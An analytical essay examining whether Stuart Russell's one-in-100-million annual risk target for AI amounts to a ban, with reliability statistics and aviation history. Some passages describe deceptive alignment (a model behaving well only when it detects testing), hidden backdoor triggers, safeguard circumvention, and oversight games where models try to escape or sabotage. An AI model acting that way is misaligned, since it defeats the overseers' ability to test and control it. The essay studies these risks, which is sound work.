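# Do unattainable numerical safety targets for AI amount to a ban on its development?

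## What numerical safety target is demanded of AI, and what would make it a ban?

A numerical safety target is a maximum probability of a defined harm over a defined period, and a developer must show that its product does not exceed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to impose one on advanced AI. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to show that the yearly chance of human extinction, or of people losing control of the system, is below one in 100 million.

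Critics answer that nobody can show that the systems companies now build meet the target, and that makers of aircraft and medicines never had to meet such a figure, so the demand amounts to a ban. Proponents answer that whoever creates a risk to everyone should carry the burden of proof, which means producing the evidence and bearing the loss if there is none. They think development should therefore halt until some developer can meet the number.

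### Where one in 100 million comes from

Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he told Whitworth in late 2025 that if a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear reactor meltdown is acceptable, then the acceptable chance of extinction has to be one in 100 million to one in a billion.

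The comparison shows that the figure for extinction should be smaller, but not by how much. One could scale it by deaths. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell told Gilman that the 1986 Chernobyl accident took around 4,000 lives. Extinction would kill some 8 billion people, two million times as many, so if the limit for a meltdown is one in ten million, the limit for extinction would be one in 20 trillion. Russell proposes a much less strict limit because he also considers the risk people already live with. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he put the natural risk of extinction from giant asteroids at between one in 500 million and one in a billion per year. He took the best reactors' one in ten million as one end of a range and the asteroid risk as the other, and proposed to "settle on" one in 100 million.

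That is a round number from the middle of a range that spans a factor of 100. His argument would hold equally well with one in 50 million or one in 300 million. Two days before the episode came out, he gave the same figure in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony, in which he presented the figure as roughly the risk that "the human race would accept as reasonable". Below, "reactor-grade bound" means a target at least as strict as those for nuclear accidents.

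The principle that providers must prove their AI systems safe predates the numerical target. In July 2023 Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that providers must show that a regulated product meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he added, but he gave no probability. That December Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, repeated the principle for a Senate forum and conceded that "safe" was still too general and ill-defined a requirement. As a minimum, he asked for proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people.

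By December 2025 the principle came with a number, though the number did not always refer to the same harm. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety work, Russell asked for proof that the companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

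### Why his figures for the gap differ

Russell usually adds how far the companies fall short of the target, and here the reports disagree widely. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, heard him speak in Munich in January 2026, and Mint (2026) covered a talk in New Delhi the following month. Set beside the two interviews of 2025, the figures look like this:

| Report | Reactor meltdown, per year | Tolerable AI risk, per year | Estimates from the companies | Stated gap |
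|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Diary Of A CEO | 1 in 1 million; best plants 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 25% | millions of times |
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 10% to 25% | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Koch | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 10% | 10 million times |
| Mint | 1 in 10 million (Europe) | not given | 10% to 20%; some engineers 60% or 70% | 10 to 50 million times |

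Some of the spread comes from which estimate Russell uses. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, the Munich figure, and using a range of 10% to 50% gives the New Delhi figure. The lowest gap in the table matches 10% divided by the two reactor figures, one in a million and one in ten million, rather than by the tolerable risk listed beside it, although Russell did not show his calculation.

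All of these ratios also compare different kinds of quantities. The target is a rate per year, while the companies' percentages are total chances of extinction with no stated period. As Russell explained in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, those chances apply "if they succeed in their project", which means building superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The harm varies as well. Whitworth describes the 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which is a wider category than extinction. Russell himself, on The Diary Of A CEO, called the 25% a "seat of the pants guess", so a ratio based on it can be no more exact than that guess.

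### How to read a probability target

To compare such numbers at all, one has to know the harm, the period, the unit and the confidence required.

A numerical target must first specify the harm, because a limit suited to one outcome may be absurd for another. On the podcast, Russell specified "extinction or loss of control, let's say". If extinction would come about through loss of control, then loss of control is at least as likely as extinction by that path, so applying the same limit to it is stricter. In the comment for the Future of Life Institute, he explained that he treats the two alike because people who lose control can no longer determine whether they survive. Lesser disasters would have their own limits. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments in February 2026 to "set acceptable levels of risk for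 each type of consequence".

The period matters just as much, and converting between periods takes one line of algebra. Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% over ten years and spreads it evenly. Call the yearly chance *p*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all ten is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself ten times, which has to equal 80%:

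(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.8, so *p* = 1 − 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 0.022

The 20% works out to about 2.2% a year, which is some 2.2 million times the target of one in 100 million. Dividing the raw 20% by the target would have given 20 million, nearly ten times too much.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Ten per cent over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or roughly a million times the target. The same 10% spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, which is still around 100,000 times the target. Changing the period can therefore change the gap by a factor of ten or more, but these estimates remain far above the target.

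Spreading the risk evenly across years is a simplification. If most of the danger falls in the year when a company first runs a superintelligent system, the risk in that year is far above the average, and a yearly limit has to hold then too. Even over a century, a risk of one in 100 million per year adds up to only one in a million.

A limit also depends on its unit, the thing that the risk is counted against. A reactor limit usually applies to a single plant. If 400 plants each carry a one-in-a-million yearly chance of meltdown, the world should expect one about every 2,500 years. An aviation limit may apply to each flight-hour, so one in a billion becomes three in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. Russell's statements leave the unit for AI unclear. One in 100 million could apply to each system, to each company or to all the AI in the world. Fifty systems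 that each just met the limit would together carry a risk of one in two million per year. But humanity can go extinct only once, and Russell's comparison with asteroids concerns the total risk to everyone, which suggests that the limit covers all AI together. If so, a regulator would have to divide the one in 100 million among developers, and each would face a tighter limit than that.

The last item is how confident the developer must be. A developer may have a best estimate of one in 100 million and still admit that the true figure could be one in 10,000. Whether that developer passes depends on whether the rule applies to the best estimate or to an upper limit that the risk almost certainly stays under. Russell's wording shifts on this too. He asked for "proof" in the Future of Life Institute comment and "confidence" in the testimony that PC Gamer quotes, and he told Whitworth that people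 must be "absolutely sure". He has been clearer about the evidence he has in mind. On the podcast he described how nuclear operators calculate a plant's risk from its components, backup systems, warning lights and operating procedures, and how they had to redo the mathematics at every stage as the risk came down.

### Kinds of ban

People on both sides use the word "ban" loosely, and several different rules go by that name.

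An outright ban forbids an activity and sets no condition for allowing it again. Russell supports a narrow one, and in his 2023 Senate testimony he called for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings. A moratorium forbids an activity until a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned by then. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a six-month moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

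A conditional prohibition is a ban that lifts when a stated condition is met, however long that takes. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell signed, is a conditional prohibition. So is his own proposal, although he insists that "we're not banning anything". In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared his proposal to a barrier across a track that a developer can pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. He was responding to Amodei's call to slow AI development, and likened slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60.

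Prior authorisation works product by product. Nobody may sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and the regulator approves some and refuses others. Russell told Gilman in mid-2026 that the White House had begun talking to the major AI companies about a regime resembling the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. Until then, the US government had let companies sell a model unless it objected. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release and lifted the restrictions some weeks later. Under prior authorisation, Anthropic would have needed the government's approval before selling the model.

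A de facto ban is a rule that does not prohibit an activity in words but that nobody can comply with while carrying it on. The term describes what a rule does in practice, so a conditional prohibition may also be a de facto ban, and a scheme of prior authorisation becomes one if the regulator sets a standard that no applicant can reach. Three questions help to tell when that has happened:

1. Can anyone comply now? If some developers can and others cannot, the rule is a strict standard that shuts out the weaker ones. If nobody can, it stops the activity for the time being.
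2. Is there a known route to compliance? A company that can see which experiments or designs would satisfy the regulator faces a delay and a bill. Where nobody can describe such a route, the halt has no foreseeable end.
3. Would the rule's authors accept compliance if it came? If they would raise the bar again, the stated condition is a pretext.

These questions can have different answers. A rule may stop all work today even though engineers know how to meet it in five years, and the people who wrote it may hope that they will. Russell's remarks bear on the second and third questions. He told Whitworth that he thinks AI can be both superintelligent and safe, but only by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the companies are not following. He contrasted his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who he said see no way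 to do it. Anyone who shares their view would expect a conditional prohibition to stop the same work as an outright ban for the foreseeable future.

### What the rule would cover

How much a rule forbids also depends on the stage at which it applies. Most of Russell's statements concern release. His July 2023 testimony covers systems that companies deploy or sell, and in Munich he again asked for the demonstration before deployment. A rule on release would still let a company train a model and study it. But a system running on its developer's own computers can do damage before release. In the September 2026 interview with NDTV, Russell asked for preconditions for release, then went further and said that countries need "cast-iron guarantees" that AI of the type people could lose control of "cannot be built, let alone deployed". A numerical target on building would be much more demanding, because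 the developer would have to show the risk of a system before it exists, without being able to test it.

The effect of a target also depends on which systems it covers. AI includes spam filters and route planners, whose makers could presumably explain in a paragraph why their products won't cause extinction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a rule for it would cover products that companies already sell. A rule confined to superintelligence could exempt those products, provided that someone can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligent system.

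Russell told the Senate in 2023 that researchers did not know how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development could lead to such a risk. A limit on the probability of extinction avoids part of this difficulty because it specifies the outcome and leaves each developer to submit an analysis showing that its system stays within the limit. Legislators would still have to decide which developers must submit one.

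## Can any developer show such a number today?

A developer can run its system and count the failures, or it can argue from how the system works that failure is unlikely. For the most capable AI systems, neither kind of evidence comes close to showing that the chance of failure is as low as one in 100 million per year.

### What testing can show

Suppose a machine runs *n* times without failing. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a machine that rarely fails will often get through *n* trials by luck. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on *p* at the value where so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

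(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials run without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is about three in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, an engineer needs about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Russell's one in 100 million per year would take about 300 million years without a failure. Even at 50% confidence, it would take about 69 million.

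Even specialists sometimes claim too much from a clean record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-signed, suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean million miles. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about three in a million miles.

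Engineers can shorten the wait by testing many copies at once. Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated the effect in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

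AI companies can test for some harms quickly because they can copy their software and run it fast. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot company that ran 300 million test conversations without a harmful answer could claim a limit of one in 100 million per conversation. But somebody would have to judge all those answers, and a product that holds a billion conversations a day could still give ten harmful answers daily at that rate. Companies can't test for extinction this way. If the limit covers all the AI in the world, one trial is a year of the whole world, and the world can't be copied for testing.

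Developers fix the faults they find, but this may not improve reliability fast enough to make up for short tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at the test record of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

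A fix can also introduce a new fault, and then the earlier clean record no longer applies to the program in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that running the software for a long time again seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. An AI company that retrains its model every few months would face this problem with each version.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software, though they accepted that testing can support more modest claims. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the work. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can quantify software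 reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The difficulty is in demonstrating extremely low failure rates. Aviation regulators have certified aircraft despite this difficulty. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

### Why AI and extinction are harder still

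The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. That is a reasonable goal for flight software, since engineers know roughly what a flight looks like. But people use a general-purpose AI model for tasks its developer never thought of, and some try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They add that somebody could plant a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect.

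A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested. If a dangerous system behaves well only when it detects a test, its test record will look the same as a safe system's, however long the test runs. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. Faults in flight software, by contrast, do not depend on whether an inspector is present.

Extinction poses a further problem because nobody could investigate it afterwards. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorder, and the airline industry adds the accident to its statistics. In the 2025 podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball, who had helped to write the White House's AI Action Plan, said there was no persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute,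 answered that by definition nobody could have seen an extinction.

The absence of past extinctions is poor evidence that the risk is low, because anyone able to check the record will find none. This does not show that the risk is high. Researchers can instead count lesser events, such as attempts by AI systems to evade their controls. To estimate the chance of extinction from those counts, they need an argument about how often such an event would lead to catastrophe.

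### How far argument can go

Engineers usually arrive at very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail at once only once in 100 million times. A fault tree applies this reasoning to a whole plant by tracing which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI developers could do something similar by using several models to screen for malicious inputs.

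Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause defeats both once in 100,000 times, the combined failure rate is at least one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than the multiplication gives. Butler and Finelli studied having several teams write the same program separately, so that one version could work where another failed. They found that experiments could not establish independence at the failure rates required. AI models trained on much the same text may well share blind spots too.

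A more general difficulty applies to any safety argument, however it reaches its number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied it while physicists were debating whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. When experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they are giving the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The chance that people actually face is:

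P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

P(*X* | *A*) is the experts' figure. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that they made a mistake.

Take a developer whose safety argument yields exactly one in 100 million per year. Suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%. Then:

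P(*X*) = 0.00000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, a thousand times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation to yield one in a trillion would lower the total by almost nothing. The chance of a flaw would have to be one in a million to bring its contribution down to one in 100 million, and even then the target would leave no room for any other risk.

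A one in 1,000 chance of error is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also report that hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on the calculations. One survey they cite found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Engineers who calculate the risk of extinction would presumably check their work more carefully, but one in a million is a very demanding standard.

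Physicists have offered much smaller numbers than Russell's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in Oxford in which the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify treating such a figure as the actual chance of disaster.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could make the true risk lower just as easily as higher, but an estimate of one in 100 million leaves almost no room for error below it and a great deal above. They also argue that the possibility of a flaw doesn't make every safety claim hopeless, because a second argument that does not rely on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. In the example above, two fully independent arguments would both fail one time in a million, which brings the total risk down to about one in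 50 million, only twice the target. This again requires independence, which two teams lack if they share a mistaken theory of how neural networks behave.

The 1% in the example is a guess, and the result depends on it. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people, with no further regulation, at about 0.01%. Spread over ten years, that is one in 100,000 per year. If that figure replaces the 1% in the formula, a single argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed gives a total of about one in 50 million. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90%. If the yearly risk were near that, the same argument would give a total of about one in 1,100, which is about 90,000 times the target.

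How close a developer can come to the target depends heavily on how dangerous someone thought AI was before hearing the developer's argument. Someone who shares Ball's view would think one very careful argument could nearly meet the target, while someone who shares Tegmark's would also want the chance of a flaw in that argument to be around one in 100 million. A regulator applying the rule would have to choose a starting figure, and the evidence doesn't yet settle which one.

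### Guaranteed Safe AI

Russell and Tegmark have both publicly backed Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme meant to make such bounds attainable. In describing the programme, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing cannot provide the assurance needed, and propose that engineers build systems they can prove things about. They cite bridges as a precedent: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

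The programme has a predecessor in aviation software. *Design for Validation* proposed that engineers should avoid designs whose reliability depends on quantities they cannot measure accurately. Guaranteed Safe AI extends that approach from software to its effects on the world, and has these components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where it is uncertain, lean towards overstating the danger.
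- The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. "Do not harm a human" would need formal definitions of harm and of causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to write. Ideally, they say, society would decide by collective deliberation how much risk to allow.
- The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

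In operation, the AI would propose an action, and the surrounding machinery would allow it only if the verifier could show that it stayed within the specification. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the chance of a violation, which is what a numerical target requires. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow estimates that converge on a correct upper limit with more computation, though a developer who stops early cannot be sure how far off the estimate is.

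Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: in its theory, its model or its calculations. A verifier mostly deals with the calculations. It can bring the chance of a mathematical error close to zero, which would be a real improvement on a report full of spreadsheets. But if the world model leaves out something that matters, the harm can still happen despite a valid proof.

In his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson based his objections largely on this gap. He argued that proofs can at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Engineers would also need detailed data about the world's initial state to draw conclusions about real events. His example was NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing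 would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson also thought that any guarantees would hold only over short periods, and that the programme's supporters were promising failure rates of 0%.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, answers him. It grants that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as what it states is true. For example, engineers can rely on a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without knowing the exact temperature or the complete starting conditions. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. The reply also answers the charge of promising 0% by pointing out that the programme covers proven limits too, such as a guarantee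 that some quantity has at most a 1% chance of leaving its safe range.

The reply treats short time horizons as a design choice. Operators could let an AI run for a fixed period, then shut it down unless the verifier clears it again. They could also pair it with a simpler backup controller, so the verifier would only have to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next few steps. Sensors would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to the backup if they diverged.

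These measures suit a machine whose failures develop visibly. They are less reassuring for an AI that might persuade people of something or design a virus, since the harm may be irreversible before any measurement differs from the prediction. It is also unclear how anyone would know that a world model is sound to within one in 100 million. The reply's main example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose engineers modelled the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but according to the reply it had no certified limit on its error.

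A proof about a program is also easier than a proof about everything the program might affect. To prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions, an engineer needs to describe only the software and the motors. Proving that it never contributes to a catastrophe anywhere would require describing every other computer and person it could reach, including weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

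The reply admits that the formally verified systems in use are simpler than those the programme needs, and that they take a great deal of labour to build. Its author hopes that AI tools will speed up the work, and accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much and how soon. The reply claims only that the programme deserves serious investment. That is enough to defend the programme as research, but a developer seeking permission to release a system would need a finished guarantee.

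### An attempt to measure control

Several AI companies study a different approach, scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The hope is that people can check a weak model themselves, use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, and continue up the chain to systems far beyond human ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), Tegmark and three MIT students tried to estimate how often such a chain would work.

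The researchers treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Language models played both roles against each other in four games, and the researchers used the results to give each model an Elo score for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

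In Mafia, five villagers had to work out which player was secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argued opposite sides of a question and a third judged who was right. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a harmful change in a program while another looked for it. Wargames was set at a fictional AI company whose system tried to escape over five simulated months, while another model tried to stop it and a third narrated what happened.

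Stronger models made better Guards in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were hardly any better at being Houdini, which the researchers took as a good sign for oversight. In Backdoor Code, however, extra ability helped Houdini, the saboteur, more than it helped the Guard. Stronger saboteurs did better because they were more likely to write a change that worked, not because they hid it better.

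From these trends the researchers calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They tried chains of up to 20 steps and kept the best one. For a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer, the results were:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance that oversight succeeds | Chance that it fails |
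|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot the sabotage | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The Debate figure looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap in ability widens.

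In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said this work had found that control fails 92% of the time "in our most optimistic scenario". The main results do not support that. The failure rate is 48.3% in the most favourable game and 90.6% in the least favourable, Wargames. A rate of 92% would fit the pessimistic end of the range at this gap, or a wider gap in one of the harder games, but neither is the most optimistic case.

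None of these figures measures the chance of losing control of a real AI. Engels and colleagues note that the models were following instructions to deceive, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. The researchers used results from single games to calculate how a chain of overseers would perform, rather than running one. They assumed that the trends continue and that the steps do not affect one another. They suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic tests, could one day be used to estimate the chance that a powerful AI escapes human control.

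Even then, the rule of three would limit what the method could show. The researchers played 50 Wargames for each pair of models. A Guard that won all 50 would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 6%. Showing a rate below one in 100 million for a single round of oversight would take about 300 million games without a loss, and those games would still have to resemble real oversight.

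Engels and colleagues add that the risks accumulate if developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven rounds.

### The estimates people give instead

Most of the percentages in the public argument are personal judgements. Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% differ by a factor of 9,000, and neither man gave a range of uncertainty. The two figures also describe different events, since Ball's covers only outcomes with mass killing and Tegmark's covers any loss of control. Engels and colleagues attribute an estimate of 10% to 20% to Amodei, while Tegmark quoted him in the debate as saying 15% to 25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible.

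Ball opposes the ban, yet even his estimate of the risk, spread over a century, is a hundred times the target. He was not offering a careful calculation, and he said that an intellectually honest person cannot put the risk at zero. But the gap is so large that a developer could not meet the target even by persuading everyone to share his optimism.

Researchers have started to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to replace such guesses with analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions proposals of this kind from 2025, but describes the use of established risk and reliability methods on frontier AI as comparatively limited. It also reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. A developer who submitted a number to a regulator in 2026 would therefore also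 have to defend the method behind it, without an agreed standard to appeal to.

### Impossible, or only unmet?

The target is attainable in principle. Combining enough independent arguments can make the chance that all of them are wrong as low as one likes, and the maker of a spam filter could presumably meet the target already. Littlewood and Strigini limited their claim with the words "at present", and Dalrymple and colleagues have described what a sufficient argument might look like.

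No foreseeable improvement in testing will let a company observe 300 million years of the world, so any developer that shows a powerful AI meets the target will have to do so mainly by argument. Developers of today's general-purpose models don't have the necessary arguments either, because they cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings or describe everything it might affect.

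The target is impossible to meet with present methods, and nobody can say with confidence how long that will last. Companies could spend more, but they do not yet know how to meet it. Guaranteed Safe AI is still a research programme, and its hardest part, a trustworthy model of the world, needs methods that its supporters hope AI will help them invent.

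## Did aircraft, medicines and reactors meet numerical targets before they were used?

A government may require a product to pass a review before people use it, and it may also make a maximum probability of harm the test. Critics of the target treat these two requirements as one when they point out that people flew in aircraft and took medicines long before anyone could calculate the danger. Aircraft and medicines were in use for years before governments required a review, while private nuclear plants needed a licence from the start. Numerical limits came later in aviation and nuclear power, and medicine still has no general one.

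### Flying before approval

The US Post Office began flying mail in 1918. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* reports that one airmail pilot died for roughly every 115,000 miles flown in 1919, and that 35 had died by 1926. Anyone could buy an old government aeroplane for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it. Time's *Aeronautics* carried a trade association's count for 1922, when Americans operated about 1,200 civilian aircraft. Established companies flew half of them and had 12 accidents, while itinerant "gypsy" pilots had 122.

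Downs recounts in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that much of the pressure for regulation came from the aviation industry, which faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured being regulated, though Downs thinks this was not quite accurate. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

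The first regulations followed on 31 December. Every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce now needed a licence, as did its pilot and mechanics. General Aviation News (2011) quotes the requirement that an aircraft be licensed before carrying persons for hire. Owners of existing aircraft who applied by 1 May 1927 could keep flying until 1 July while the government processed their applications, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) biography of the lawyer who ran the new system. Officials also began issuing type certificates, which approve a design rather than a single machine. They had issued nine by the end of June 1927 and 287 by mid-January 1930, according to another FAA account of his career, *William P MacCracken Jr*.

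Flying remained very dangerous. There were 51 fatal accidents in 1929, according to Jeff Marcus of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, whom MIT cites. The same accident rate at today's level of traffic would mean 7,000 a year. Time's *AERONAUTICS* reported in 1930 that a man who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airliners might expect to die in his 282nd year of flying. On sightseeing trips, lessons and other unscheduled flights, he might expect to die in his 36th.

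MIT gives an airline-industry figure for 2022 that works out to about a one in nine million chance of death per flight. If each flight covers 1,000 miles, a man who flies 10,000 miles a year could expect to fly for some 900,000 years before dying in a crash. Officials in the 1920s licensed aircraft that were thousands of times more dangerous by this measure, and no rule set a maximum acceptable risk.

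### One in a billion flight-hours

For decades, regulators relied mainly on the rule that no single failure could be allowed to bring an aircraft down. As aircraft systems grew more complex, the FAA revised its rules in 1970 to make manufacturers consider combinations of failures as well. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) explained the change and was the first FAA guidance to give numerical values for the probability terms in the rules.

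The numbers came from Britain, where officials had worked them out in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current version of the guidance, sets out the derivation:

1. The British officials put the chance of a severe accident from any cause at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems accounted for a tenth of these accidents. A new design should therefore have fewer than one such accident in ten million flight-hours.
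3. Checking that all the hazards together stayed under that total was "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". The officials instead assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more faults can produce, such as the loss of all control over pitch. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit for each is:

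(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Sources differ on the starting point. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* begins with four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million, and regulators chose one per ten million because they wanted an improvement. In the Concorde version, one per ten million only holds new aircraft to the existing rate. Both versions then divide by 100, the assumed number of ways a typical airliner can fail.

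The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to crashes overall. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A single failure condition that just meets the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is not expected to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. But 100 such conditions, each just meeting the limit, would cause seven or eight catastrophic accidents on average. Pilot error, weather and poor maintenance could cause more.

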